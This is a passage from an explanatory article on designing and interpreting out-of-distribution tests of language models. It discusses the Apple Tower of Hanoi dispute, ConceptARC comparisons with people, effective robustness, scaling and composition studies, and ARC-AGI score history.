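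The number of experiments matters as much as the final score. If the hidden rule is one of 64,000, even a perfect experimenter with the full list will sometimes need at least 16 yes-or-no results to identify it, because 15 results can distinguish only 2^15 = 32,768 rules. A model that needs 20 experiments uses evidence far more efficiently than one that needs 2,000. Counting experiments comes close to measuring what Chollet means by intelligence, but it leaves out what the model already knew.

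Prior knowledge could also be a simpler explanation for a model's success. Sums and orderings are familiar, and puzzles about guessing a number rule are common, so a model might succeed by trying well-known patterns until one fits. The designer can test this explanation by writing a short program that tries simple rules in order of length. If the program needs no more experiments than the model, the test doesn't require anything beyond a list of common patterns. Harder domains could have objects whose behaviour depends on what happened earlier, or several rules that interact. Interactive games such as those in ARC-AGI-3 go further by also hiding the goal.

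### Matching the design to the claim

None of these designs can show on its own that language models generalise out of distribution. For each design, the table gives the strongest claim that a good score can reasonably support and the main precaution the design needs.

| Design | Claim that a good score supports | Easier explanation | Precaution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater length | The model can use a method beyond the lengths it trained on | It met such lengths in related tasks | Use a model with known training data, and report accuracy by length |
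| New combinations | The model can combine familiar parts in new ways | It had seen the parts together, perhaps in the outputs | Search both the inputs and the outputs of the training data |
| Prompts that break a rule | An architecture can learn rules as separate parts | This rule happens to suit the architecture | Test several sets of rules, and check in-distribution accuracy first |
| New names | The model doesn't depend on familiar wording | It recognises the puzzle and translates it back | Use neutral invented words, and compare recognised with unrecognised puzzles |
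| Changed rule | The model can apply a stated rule against its habits | It converts the task into the usual one | Include rules with no standard conversion, and test the usual rule too |
| Rare language | The model or agent can express a known solution in an unfamiliar form | Its tools or a familiar language do the hard part | Include a Python baseline, and test with and without each tool |
| Invented world | The model can discover unfamiliar rules from evidence | It tries common patterns until one fits | Compare it with a simple program that does the same |

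## Ruling out other explanations of failure and success

Cognitive scientists distinguish between *performance*, which is what a person does on a test, and *competence*, the underlying ability. A person can get the product of two 20-digit numbers wrong despite knowing how to multiply, or get it right without knowing how, by copying a neighbour's answer. Tests of language models need the same distinction, because a model may fail when a puzzle has no solution or the answer would exceed an output limit, and it may succeed by using a pattern that happens to work on the test items.

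### Apple's puzzle experiments

The best-known dispute over how to interpret a failure began with a paper from Apple in June 2025. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested *reasoning models*, which write out long working before they answer, on four puzzles:

- Tower of Hanoi, where the solver moves *n* disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2^n − 1 moves.
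- Checker Jumping, where *n* red and *n* blue checkers on a line swap sides by sliding or jumping. This takes at least (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
- River Crossing, where *n* actors and their *n* agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too.
- Blocks World, the same kind of block-stacking problem as Blocksworld.

The experimenters could make each puzzle larger without changing its rules, so they tested the models on longer problems of the same kind. A simulator checked every move. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 could use up to 64,000 tokens, and the team analysed 25 attempts per model at each puzzle size.

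The accuracy of every reasoning model fell to nearly zero as the puzzles grew. On the Tower of Hanoi, the collapse began at seven or eight disks. The models wrote more working as the puzzles got harder, but wrote less near the point of collapse, although they mostly had plenty of tokens left. Putting the solution algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping in the prompt made almost no difference.

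Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed general reasoning abilities beyond certain levels of complexity. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect at the 31 moves of the five-disk Tower of Hanoi but failed at an 11-move river crossing with three pairs, and they suspected that this was because larger river crossings are rare on the web and so in the training data. This is the sceptics' usual explanation, but nobody outside Anthropic could check it against the training data.

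### Impossible puzzles and output limits

Some of the river-crossing puzzles were impossible. As Lawsen (2025) pointed out in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment written largely by Claude Opus, six or more pairs cannot cross in a boat that holds three people. The models scored zero on these puzzles. Shojaee and colleagues have since removed the impossible puzzles, and reply that most models had already failed the three-pair version, which is solvable.

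Lawsen's other main objection was that the models did not have room to answer. A move in the Tower of Hanoi takes about 10 tokens to write, so the list of moves soon becomes very long:

| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the list of moves |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 |

With 13 or more disks, the answer alone exceeds the 64,000-token limit, and the revised Apple paper leaves out those sizes. But the list of moves for eight disks takes up only 4% of the limit. Lawsen accepts that the collapse comes well before the limit and suggests that the models chose to stop early. In someone else's replication, a model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long".

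Shojaee and colleagues answer this by looking at where the first mistake occurs. With eight disks, it typically came at around move 40 of 255. A model that had only cut its answer short would have given a correct but incomplete list, so Lawsen's explanation does not fit these errors well. It could still be partly right if the models also cut their working short and so made more mistakes.

Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that solves the 15-disk Tower of Hanoi, and reports "very high accuracy", though from too few trials for a firm conclusion. Shojaee and colleagues object that the programs for these puzzles are well known and probably in the training data. Their objection is reasonable, since the Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise. Researchers have to specify whether a test of generalisation measures a model's ability to produce a method, which writing the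 program shows, or to carry it out, which writing the moves shows.

Long answers may also fail by chance. If a model gets each token right with a probability of 99.99%, independently of the others, it will complete a 10,000-token answer without error only 37% of the time. To test whether random sampling caused the collapse, Shojaee and colleagues made DeepSeek-R1 always choose its most likely token. The model then collapsed at 8 disks instead of 9 on the Tower of Hanoi, and at 4 blocks instead of 30 on Blocks World. Random sampling therefore did not cause the collapse, but since changing a decoding setting can move the point of collapse so far, that point is not a fixed limit on what the model can do.

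### Later replications

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro, using only solvable river crossings. The model reliably got 100 pairs across in a four-person boat, but it struggled with four or five pairs and a three-person boat. It also had little trouble with a two-person boat, the size with which the models Apple tested failed at three pairs.

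The 100-pair puzzle is easier than it sounds because two pairs can cross, one pair can row back, and these two moves can be repeated until everyone is across. This routine never separates an actor from their agent and takes 197 crossings. The result shows that Gemini could keep up a simple routine for a long time, but not that it could plan a difficult crossing. It also shows that the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty.

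The replication supported Apple's finding on the Tower of Hanoi. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked Gemini for only a few moves at a time, continuing from the position reached so far, and it still failed consistently at around eight disks. The length of a single answer can't explain this failure. However, each prompt began in the middle of the puzzle, so Gemini had to work out again what to do next, which may be harder than continuing its own list of moves.

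Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, offer a different explanation. At each step of a repetitive task, a model should attend to only a few earlier tokens, but it also gives a little weight to irrelevant ones. Raju and Netrapalli suppose that these small errors add up as the task gets longer, and that the model outputs a wrong token once the total crosses a threshold. Under some further assumptions, the accuracy on a task of length *c* is

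accuracy = γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) / Γ(q/2)

where Γ is the gamma function and γ is its incomplete version. The parameter *r* reflects the amount of noise per token, and *q* is roughly the number of wrong tokens that compete with the right one. When q = 2, the formula simplifies to

accuracy = 1 − exp(−1/(rc²))

If r is 0.0001, accuracy is 98% at length 50, 63% at 100, 22% at 200 and 6% at 400. A graph of these figures would look like a sudden collapse, even though the model does the same thing at every length.

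To test this on the Tower of Hanoi, Raju and Netrapalli kept the number of disks at 10 and varied only the number of moves they asked for. They labelled the disks in random order so that a memorised solution would not work, and gave the model a simple rule for choosing which disk to move. Accuracy still collapsed as the list of moves got longer, and the formula fitted the decline well. It also fitted most of their other results, from eight tasks, three models and about 200,000 prompts.

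A curve with two adjustable parameters can fit many kinds of decline, so the fit alone is not strong evidence for the mechanism. The explanation led to a remedy, which is better evidence. If models lose track of which digit they are working on, labelling each digit with its place should help. With such labels, Gemini 2.5 Flash multiplied more accurately than the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did without them.

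One exception fits the sceptics' view better. On ordinary addition, the formula failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro until the prompt made the model follow a fixed procedure. Raju and Netrapalli think the model had been using different methods for numbers of different lengths, which would be unexpected if it had learned a single general rule.

The 2025 models' collapse on the Tower of Hanoi was therefore real, and neither the output limit nor ignorance of the method explains it. The most likely cause is that the models could not carry out a long procedure reliably. Sceptics who claimed only this were right about those models. The results give much less support to the claim that the models could not reason about puzzles larger than the ones they had seen.

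### Controls for a failed test

A short program could have prevented the mistake with River Crossing. With six pairs, each of the 12 people and the boat can be on either bank, so there are at most 2^13 = 8,192 positions. A computer can search all of them almost instantly and show that no solution exists. Where an exhaustive search is too slow, the designer can create each puzzle by working backwards from the solution with reversible moves, or include only puzzles that a conventional solver has solved.

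The designer should also calculate the length of the longest correct answer and leave ample room for working. Apple's prompt told the models to include a complete list of moves whenever they explored a possible solution. With ten disks, six such lists would almost fill the 64,000 tokens. Lawsen notes that the models mostly ignored this instruction on large puzzles, but a model that followed it would have been at a disadvantage. Asking for the first 50, 100 or 200 moves of the same puzzle, as Raju and Netrapalli did, varies the length of the answer while keeping the size of the puzzle fixed.

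An easy version of a test in the same format shows whether the model understands what kind of answer to give. Apple's test included one, the five-disk puzzle, and the models could list its moves.

When a model passes the easy version and fails the hard one, it helps to know what kind of mistake it made. *LEAD* (2026) describes tests on the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping in which the model writes down the position after every move. This record shows whether the model chose a wrong move from a correct position or chose a correct move but got the resulting position wrong.

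Finally, the instructions should match the scoring. Apple's Blocks World prompt asked for the smallest number of moves, but the simulator accepted any valid solution. Finding the shortest solution is in general much harder than finding a valid one, so a model that followed the prompt may have wasted computation on a requirement that did not affect its score.

### Fair comparison with people

Shojaee and colleagues did not test people on the puzzles. Many people who understand the Tower of Hanoi would probably make a mistake while writing out 255 moves, and we would call this carelessness, not a failure to reason. Comparing models with people shows how much of a model's failure comes from the test itself, but only if both do the same task.

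It is hard to decide what "the same task" is. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, compared models with people on ConceptARC, a set of ARC-style puzzles that each focus on a simple concept such as "inside and outside". They gave the models each puzzle either as an image or as a grid of digits that stand for colours. The people, who had taken part in an earlier study, saw only images:

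| | Digits | Images | Images, with Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 77.1% | 5.6% | 29.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 4.2% | 5.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.2% | 5.2% | 6.9% |
| People | Not tested | 73.0% | Not tested |

o3 did slightly better than people when given digits, but far worse when given images. If the claim is about abstract reasoning, people and models can fairly use whichever format they each handle best, because otherwise the test mostly measures visual perception. If the claim is that a model can do what a person does with the same information, both should get the images. In either case, people and models should get the same number of attempts. Beger and colleagues gave them one attempt each, while the ARC Prize competition allows two.

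Human scores can also help separate unfamiliarity from difficulty. Shojaee and colleagues noticed that models did worse on the 2025 edition of AIME, an American mathematics competition, than on the 2024 edition, while human contestants did better. So the 2025 problems were probably not harder, and a likely explanation for the models' drop is that the 2024 problems had entered their training data. The comparison is only suggestive, because different people take part each year.

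A designer can make the same comparison more directly by testing one human group on both the familiar and the shifted items. If people's scores fall from 90% to 80% and a model's fall from 95% to 60%, the model has lost 25 points more. The shift has to be new to the people too, so programmers who use base 16 every day would not be a fair comparison group for a test of unusual number bases. People who have never heard of number bases would need the same explanation that the model gets in its prompt.

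### Right answers from the wrong rule

*Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (Mitchell, 2023) found a large gap between GPT-4 and people on ConceptARC. Some models have since closed this gap on the digit version, so it matters how they solve the puzzles. To find out, Beger and colleagues, who include Mitchell, asked the models to state the rule behind each puzzle as well as give the answer. They then sorted the rules into those that captured the intended idea, those that fitted the examples in an unintended way, and those that did not fit the examples.

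In one puzzle, the intended rule is to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini's rule was to sort the objects by size, then by the number that stands for their colour, and remove the first two. This rule fitted the examples, but the numbers are arbitrary labels, and Gemini got the test grid wrong. In another puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle. Claude looked for the least frequent colours and chose the one with the second-smallest number, which happened to give the right answer.

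On the digit version, o3 and Gemini each gave an unintended or incorrect rule with about 27% of their correct answers, compared with about 19% for Claude and about 7% for people. The models therefore looked more like people when judged by accuracy than when judged by the rules they stated.

The human figure is uncertain because the researchers could not classify about 19% of the rules that people gave with correct answers. If all of these rules were unintended or incorrect, the human figure would be 26%, almost the same as o3's. That is an extreme assumption, but better records of the human rules would make the comparison much stronger. People also saw colours where the models received numbers, so they could not sort by numerical colour code.

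With images, by contrast, accuracy alone would have underestimated the models, because they often recognised the intended rule but could not produce the right grid. Using Python, o3 stated the rule for 40.0% of the puzzles but produced the right grid for only 29.2%. For Gemini, the figures were 23.5% and 5.8%.

A model could find an answer in one way and then describe a different rule that gives the same result, so its stated rule does not prove how it found the answer. Beger and colleagues found that the grids followed from the stated rules in over 90% of the cases they examined, but this does not rule out that possibility. The rules also varied between runs, as only a little over half of the eligible items got the same type of rule every time when the researchers ran each model three times on 48 items.

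The designer can often avoid relying on stated rules by adding test items on which the rival rules give different answers. In the first puzzle, the middle object could be the smallest, so that sorting by size would remove the wrong one. Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) made such checks easier in *ConceptARC at Scale* by generating 1,600 new puzzles with ten test grids each. The best open model they tested, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63.5% of the grids right, but no model got all ten right in more than 24% of the puzzles.

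This stricter score is harder to achieve by luck, but a single slip fails the whole puzzle. A model that knew the right rule for every puzzle but made a mistake on one grid in ten would get all ten right only 35% of the time. Qwen would have completed only about 1% of the puzzles if its successes had been spread at random, so its results suggest that it had a reliable rule for some puzzles and not for others. A designer should report the number of puzzles with each score from zero to ten, to distinguish occasional slips from rules that work only half the time.

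### When out-of-distribution success comes from the design

Dimitriadis and Samothrakis (2025), in *Disassociating Performance from Compositional Feature Learning*, argue that even perfect OOD accuracy doesn't show that a network has learned to combine reusable parts. They trained small networks on two tasks using pictures of a coloured object. One task was to move the object left or up, and the other was to rotate it by 90 or 180 degrees. Each task had eight combinations of two shapes, two colours and two actions. The training data contained four of these, and the other four served as OOD tests.

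On the moving task, an ordinary transformer got about 40% right on the nearer OOD combinations and none right on the farthest one. A network that Dimitriadis and Samothrakis had designed to copy whole rows and columns of pixels got 100% on both. On the rotation task, it failed to generalise, as did all the others. Its last layer showed which pixel it had copied to each place. It was moving entire rows and columns, background included, and had not learned to pick out the object and move it. Moving everything gives the right picture when there is only one object.

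This is a clear example of what Chollet calls the developers doing the generalising. Unlike a language model, this network was designed specifically to shift rows of pixels. But training on many examples of one kind could give a language model a similarly narrow method.

The rotation task was a behavioural test and it exposed the problem, so the example does not show that behavioural tests are inadequate in general. A picture with a second object directly above the first would probably have exposed it too, because the network would have moved both objects left when it should have moved only one. Looking inside the network explained the failure and suggests which test to run next.

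### Testing mechanisms by intervention

In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (November 2026) combined an OOD test with a direct intervention in the model. They trained small transformers to continue patterns. Each prompt contained an example in the form ABA or ABB, followed by the first two tokens of a new sequence. For instance, the answer to "dog cup cup, pen hat" is "hat", because the example has the form ABB.

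Some versions of the training data were biased, with certain tokens appearing only as A and others only as B. A model could learn which tokens belong in which role without learning the pattern. Li and Webb tested for this by reversing the roles in the test prompts. With a vocabulary of 100 tokens, models trained on fully biased data did well on ordinary new prompts but failed the reversed ones. With a much larger vocabulary, models passed the reversed test however biased their training data were.

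The intervention tests whether the model represents the pattern separately from the tokens. Let ê_A be the average internal activity at the third token of ABA examples, and ê_B the average for ABB examples. When the model reads an ABA example, the experimenters change its activity *z* at that token to

z − ê_A + ê_B

in every layer. If this activity carries the pattern, the model should now continue the new sequence as ABB, although the prompt has not changed. Li and Webb call the share of prompts on which this happens the *flip rate*.

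With a vocabulary of 100 tokens and unbiased training data, models reached 95% accuracy on new prompts while their flip rate was only 5%. After much more training, the flip rate rose sharply. Accuracy on ordinary prompts was already high, so measuring it could not have revealed this change. Training on ten patterns instead of two also raised the flip rate to 95%, which suggests that varied data lead a model towards a more general method.

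A high flip rate is strong evidence, because changing the supposed representation of the rule changes the answer as predicted. A low flip rate is weaker evidence, because the model might represent the rule somewhere else or in another form. Li and Webb's models were also tiny by current standards, and they developed only one of the three components that earlier research had found in large language models. That component infers the pattern from the example, and the other two apply it.

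### Whether to require internal evidence

Nobody examines a pupil's brain before accepting that the pupil can add. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, argue that evaluators of language models shouldn't look for an inner trait such as intelligence either. They define a model's *generality* as its average performance over a range of tasks:

E_G(M) = average of f_M(t), for tasks t drawn from Q

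Here f_M(t) is the score of model M on task t, from 0 to 1, and Q is how often each task occurs. The formula has no term for how the model works. Dhar and colleagues add that evaluators should check how scores fall as tasks get harder, because two models with the same average score may fail on very different tasks.

This approach avoids arguments about what counts as real reasoning, but people can still dispute the choice of Q. If the tasks all resemble the training data, a high average is weak evidence of generalisation, and a sceptic will ask for other tasks. Dhar and colleagues are right that a wider range of tests can answer the sceptic without a theory of how the model works internally.

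There is still a good reason to require more evidence from models than from people. We know from long experience that a person who can add three-digit numbers can almost always add four-digit ones. We have no such experience with language models, which may pass one OOD test and fail another. This is a reason to run more tests on models, but not necessarily to look inside them. Teachers who suspect that a pupil has copied do much the same when they ask the pupil to explain the answer or solve a variation of the problem.

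Requiring internal evidence would mean that only the developers of a closed commercial model could show that it generalises, because outsiders can't examine its insides. It also isn't always clear what the right mechanism would look like. Mondorf and colleagues found that models' internal representations of ConceptARC puzzles cluster by operation, such as recolouring or moving an object, rather than by the concepts the benchmark's designers had in mind. That may be just as good a way to organise the puzzles.

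The evidence required should therefore depend on the claim. If the claim is that a model can handle a stated shift, the model should pass tests that the likely shortcuts would fail, and people should be credited with the ability only if they pass the same tests. If the claim is about the mechanism, such as Marcus's claim that a system succeeds because it manipulates symbols, it needs an experiment like Li and Webb's, because scores alone can't establish it.

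## When improvement from scaling counts as evidence

Suppose a developer replaces a model with one ten times larger, and the score on base-9 multiplication rises from 30% to 53%. The larger model may generalise better, but it has probably also trained on more text, which may include lessons on base 9. Or it may be better at multiplication in every base, in which case the rise is not evidence of a special ability with unfamiliar bases.

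### Effective robustness

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, devised a measure that allows for a model's general accuracy. They tested 204 image classifiers both on the standard test set of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and on photographs that other teams had collected differently. Let acc₁ be a model's accuracy on the standard set and acc₂ its accuracy on the shifted one. From 78 ordinary models, Taori and colleagues fitted a curve β that predicts acc₂ from acc₁. A model's *effective robustness* is its OOD accuracy minus this prediction:

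ρ = acc₂ − β(acc₁)

Here is an invented example, with base 10 as the in-distribution test and base 9 as the OOD test:

| Model | Base 10 | Base 9 | Predicted for base 9 | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 60% | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| Large A | 80% | 53% | 53% | 0 |
| Large B | 65% | 53% | 35% | 18 points |

Both large models gained 23 points in base 9. Model A's base-9 score is exactly what its base-10 score predicts. Model B improved only slightly in base 10, so its base-9 score is far above the predicted score.

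The shape of the fitted curve affects how robust a model appears. Taori and colleagues converted each accuracy *p* to its *logit*, ln(p/(1 − p)), before fitting a straight line, because accuracies can't go below 0% or above 100%. The predictions in the table come from such a line, logit(acc₂) = logit(acc₁) − 1.25. For a model with 95% accuracy in base 10, it predicts 84% in base 9. A straight line drawn through the small model and model A in ordinary percentages would predict about 70%, so a typical model would seem to have 14 points of effective robustness.

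A model with an effective robustness of zero may still have generalised. Model A gets many more base-9 problems right than the small model, which contradicts the claim that scaling could not help with them. But this improvement isn't evidence that unfamiliarity has become less of a handicap.

Positive effective robustness is not proof of generalisation either, because the measure corrects for general accuracy but not for what the training data cover. If a developer trained the small model on a few thousand base-9 exercises, its base-9 score would rise and its base-10 score would hardly change, the same pattern as model B.

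This ambiguity affects the main finding of Taori and colleagues. Of the methods they examined, only training on larger and more varied data improved robustness to several natural shifts. The gains were small, with three of the best such models 1.1 to 2.1 points above the line. Those models may have learned more general features, or their extra training photographs may have included more that resembled the test photographs. A larger dataset alone was not enough, since another model trained on 300 million images was slightly below the line.

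Taori and colleagues also define *relative robustness*, the change in OOD accuracy that a method produces. This measure helps identify methods that raise effective robustness (ρ) by making a model less accurate overall. On one test with video frames, models trained to resist deliberately misleading images had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, but their OOD accuracy was 8.5 points lower than that of comparable ordinary models. Anyone claiming that scaling improved generalisation should show a gain on both measures.

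### Why one OOD test is not enough

Boglioni and colleagues applied the same idea to language models. They used eight datasets for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another: SNLI, MNLI, SciTail, WNLI, RTE, HANS, ANLI and PAWS. They fine-tuned models from two families, OPT and OLMo 2, on up to 128 examples from SNLI or MNLI, then tested them on all eight. These are the average accuracies after training on 128 SNLI examples, where guessing gives 50%:

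| Test set | OPT 2.7B | OPT 30B | OLMo 2 7B | OLMo 2 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI (in-distribution) | 94.2% | 96.1% | 90.6% | 98.0% |
| MNLI | 78.6% | 86.0% | 70.7% | 84.1% |
| SciTail | 74.1% | 76.8% | 56.9% | 60.7% |
| RTE | 66.4% | 70.7% | 61.0% | 70.9% |
| HANS | 51.4% | 58.8% | 61.8% | 66.7% |
| ANLI | 50.6% | 53.0% | 56.3% | 65.4% |
| WNLI | 50.4% | 52.0% | 59.3% | 73.9% |
| PAWS | 50.6% | 49.7% | 64.6% | 69.6% |

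Making OPT eleven times larger, to 30B parameters, raised its OOD accuracy on MNLI by seven points to 86.0%. It did not improve accuracy on PAWS, whose sentence pairs share most of their words, and the larger model got only 49.7% there. A researcher who had tested OPT on only one of these datasets would have missed this difference and could have drawn the wrong conclusion about whether scaling improves OOD accuracy.

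The 13B version of OLMo 2, which the table omits, did worse than the 7B version on all eight datasets. It also lost ten points on SNLI itself, so the cause was probably a poor fine-tuning run rather than weaker generalisation. A researcher who saw only the OOD scores could easily have mistaken this for evidence that scaling harms generalisation.

Boglioni and colleagues then asked whether a model that does unexpectedly well on one OOD set also does unexpectedly well on another. They tested each model at successive points *t* during fine-tuning. For each OOD set *d*, they fitted a function f_d that predicts the OOD score from the in-distribution score, and calculated the residual

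e_d(t) = OOD score on d at t − f_d(in-distribution score at t)

The *partial correlation* between two OOD sets is the ordinary correlation between their residuals:

partial correlation = corr(e₁, e₂)

For example, suppose that at some point in training the in-distribution score predicts 70% on HANS and 60% on PAWS, but the model gets 75% and 57%. The residuals are +5 and −3 points. If the residuals usually have opposite signs, the partial correlation is negative, even if both scores rise over training.

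The partial correlations showed no consistent pattern. The same two datasets could be positively correlated in one model and negatively correlated in another, and the correlations did not get stronger in larger models. Because they describe fluctuations within a fine-tuning run, they don't directly show whether a bigger model that passes one OOD test will pass another. The table is more direct evidence on that point, and it also supports using several tests. However, all of these results come from one kind of task, and Boglioni and colleagues could not establish whether the test sets were in the models' pretraining data.

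### Gains at increasing distances from the training data

A designer can also vary how far the problems in a single kind of test are from the training data. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) did this for reinforcement learning, where developers scale up training by having a model attempt more problems.

Chen and colleagues first trained one copy of a model on a benchmark's training problems and another on its test problems, then scored both on the test problems. Their *oracle performance gap* is the second copy's lead over the first, as a fraction of the second copy's score. On GSM8K, a school mathematics benchmark, reinforcement learning brought Qwen2.5-7B to 91.7% with the training problems and 91.9% with the test problems, a gap of 0.2%. On MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, reinforcement learning left no gap, while fine-tuning on worked solutions left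 a gap of 35%. Chen and colleagues conclude that a problem is no longer a good test of generalisation just because the model has not seen it. A more favourable interpretation is that reinforcement learning taught the model skills that cover the whole benchmark.

For the distance test, they converted 44,785 problems into embeddings and trained models only on the 2,000 problems nearest the centre of one cluster. They sorted the rest by cosine distance from the centre of the training set, divided them into five equal bins, and drew 80 test problems from each. This is how much reinforcement learning changed the accuracy, in percentage points:

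| Model | Nearest bin | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | Farthest bin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | +2.25 | +1.25 | 0.00 | −1.00 | −3.75 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +7.25 | +6.50 | +5.00 | +1.25 | −2.50 |

The gains shrink with distance and then turn into losses. Chen and colleagues call this a performance inversion and say that training on a narrow set can harm robustness.

The losses are too small to support that. With 80 problems in a bin, a loss of 2.5 points is two problems and a loss of 3.75 points is three. If training changes the result on one problem in ten, sometimes for better and sometimes for worse, the difference in each bin has a standard error of about 3.5 points by chance.

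The trend across all five bins is better evidence, because it uses all 400 problems. A straight line through the 7B model's gains falls by 2.5 points per bin, with a standard error of about 1.1 under the same assumption. For the 3B model it falls by 1.4 points per bin, which could be chance. So the 7B model's gains probably do shrink across the bins, but the reversal is unproven.

The test has two other limits. Cosine distance mostly reflects topic, so a distant problem might need the same method as a near one. The distances are also measured from the 2,000 problems used in reinforcement learning, not from the model's pretraining data, which probably contained mathematics of every kind. The test therefore measures how far the effect of reinforcement learning extends.

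Chen and colleagues also compared model sizes on problems with a changed rule, such as doing addition before multiplication. After reinforcement learning, the 7B model scored 10.6 points higher than the 3B model on ordinary MATH problems (74.8% against 64.2%), but only 5.2 points higher on the changed ones (41.2% against 36.0%). The gap is also smaller on the logit scale. Two models are too few to fit a baseline curve, but the comparison suggests that some of the benefit of size depended on familiar rules.

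### Controlled studies of composition

Researchers can remove the doubt about training data by creating all the data themselves. In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained transformers from scratch on invented facts about 2,000 entities. Each entity had 20 facts, such as "Barack's wife is Michelle" or "Michelle was born in 1964". The models also learned combinations of these facts, such as "Barack's wife was born in 1964", and had to complete new ones without writing intermediate steps.

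The training data included every fact individually, but 5% of the facts never appeared in a combination. The in-distribution test used new combinations of the other 95%, and the out-of-distribution test used combinations of the held-out 5%.

The model fitted its training data after about 14,000 steps, when its accuracy on new in-distribution combinations was still below 10%. After roughly 50 times as many steps, it was almost perfect on them. This improvement long after a model has fitted its training data is called *grokking*. On the out-of-distribution combinations, accuracy was still zero after two million steps.

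Wang and colleagues then scaled the experiment in other ways. Adding entities, which also added data, left OOD accuracy at zero. Larger models learned in fewer steps but otherwise behaved the same. Including more combinations for each single fact made the model learn the in-distribution combinations much faster but had no effect on the OOD ones.

They found the cause by examining the model's internal activity. The lower layers looked up the first fact (Barack's wife is Michelle) and the upper layers looked up the second (Michelle was born in 1964). The model therefore needed a second copy of each fact in its upper layers. Training favoured storing a copy there only for facts that had been the second step in some combination, and the reserved facts never had been. Letting layers share parameters improved the OOD results, but that is a change of architecture rather than an increase in scale.

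The same kind of model succeeded on a different task. It learned the attributes of 1,000 entities, such as their ages, and had to identify which of two entities was older. After long training, it could also compare entities whose attributes had never appeared in a comparison. The model retrieved both entities' attributes at once in its lower layers, so it needed only one copy of each fact.

A scaling result from one kind of reasoning may therefore not carry over to another, even when the architecture is the same and data is withheld in the same way. The failure at composition also applies only to models that answer immediately. A model that first writes "Michelle" can then look up her year of birth as a new first step, and current reasoning models work this way.

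Other controlled experiments have been more favourable to scaling. In *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025) built each task by combining a few modules from a larger set. With M modules and K of them in each task, the number of possible tasks grows roughly as M^K. They trained simple feedforward networks on some of the tasks and tested them on the rest, and in some experiments they withheld 99.9% of the tasks from training.

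The networks did better on the withheld tasks as the number of training tasks grew, and given enough data, larger networks did better than smaller ones. The number of training tasks they needed grew much more slowly than the number of possible tasks. Redhardt and colleagues also proved that a network can approximate every task in such a family with a number of neurons that grows only in proportion to the number of modules. With 100 modules and three in each task, there are 161,700 combinations, but the general solution needs a number of neurons proportional to 100. A network that memorised each combination would eventually run out of neurons, so a larger problem favours the general solution.

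The result depends on what the training tasks cover. The networks failed if a module was missing from training, and did badly if some modules never appeared together with the rest. The paper's first title was *Scale leads to compositional generalization*, and the later "can lead" is more accurate.

This condition helps to reconcile the two studies. Wang and colleagues' reserved facts appeared in training only on their own, as did the word "jump" in the hardest SCAN test, and more data of the same kind did not change that. When every part appears in some combinations during training, scaling can help a model form others.

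Two more studies point to variety as the important factor. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) varied the amount of data used to train image models separately from the number of combinations it covered, and found that variety drove generalisation. In *Facts in Stats*, Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis (2025) trained small transformers to recall 100 facts embedded in ten kinds of surrounding text. They varied how many of these contexts each fact appeared in during training, then tested recall in the others. Facts with more contexts took longer to learn but eventually transferred better. When each fact appeared in very few contexts, the models never reached good OOD recall on some versions of the task, however long they were trained.

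A researcher's conclusion about whether scaling helps can also depend on whether they fine-tune the model or put examples in the prompt. *A Survey on Compositional Generalization in Applications* (2023) describes an experiment by Qiu and colleagues on translating sentences into formal expressions. When they fine-tuned the models, larger ones did no better on new combinations and sometimes did worse. When they put examples in the prompt instead, larger models did better, though still not as well as smaller fine-tuned ones.

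All of these experiments used small or old models, and none of them can show what a commercial model has learned. But they do show that the claim "scaling works" is too vague to test unless we specify whether the extra data cover new combinations or only add more examples of the same ones.

### The history of ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

For years, ARC-AGI-1 was the sceptics' best evidence that scaling does not produce generalisation. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020, and GPT-4o, which was far larger and more capable, scored only 5% in 2024. Over the same period, larger models trained on more text improved enormously on other benchmarks. The winner of a 2020 competition had already scored about 20% on ARC-AGI-1 with a program that searched through combinations of hand-written operations.

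In December 2024, OpenAI's o3-preview changed the picture. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives it 75.7% on 100 semi-private tasks with six samples per task, and 87.5% with 1,024. The main scores since 2020 are:

| Date | System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | GPT-3 | 0% | – |
| 2024 | GPT-4o | 5% | – |
| December 2024 | o3-preview, 6 samples | 75.7% | – |
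| December 2024 | o3-preview, 1,024 samples | 87.5% | – |
| April 2025 | o3 as released, medium effort | 53% | 2.9% |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | – | 37.6% |
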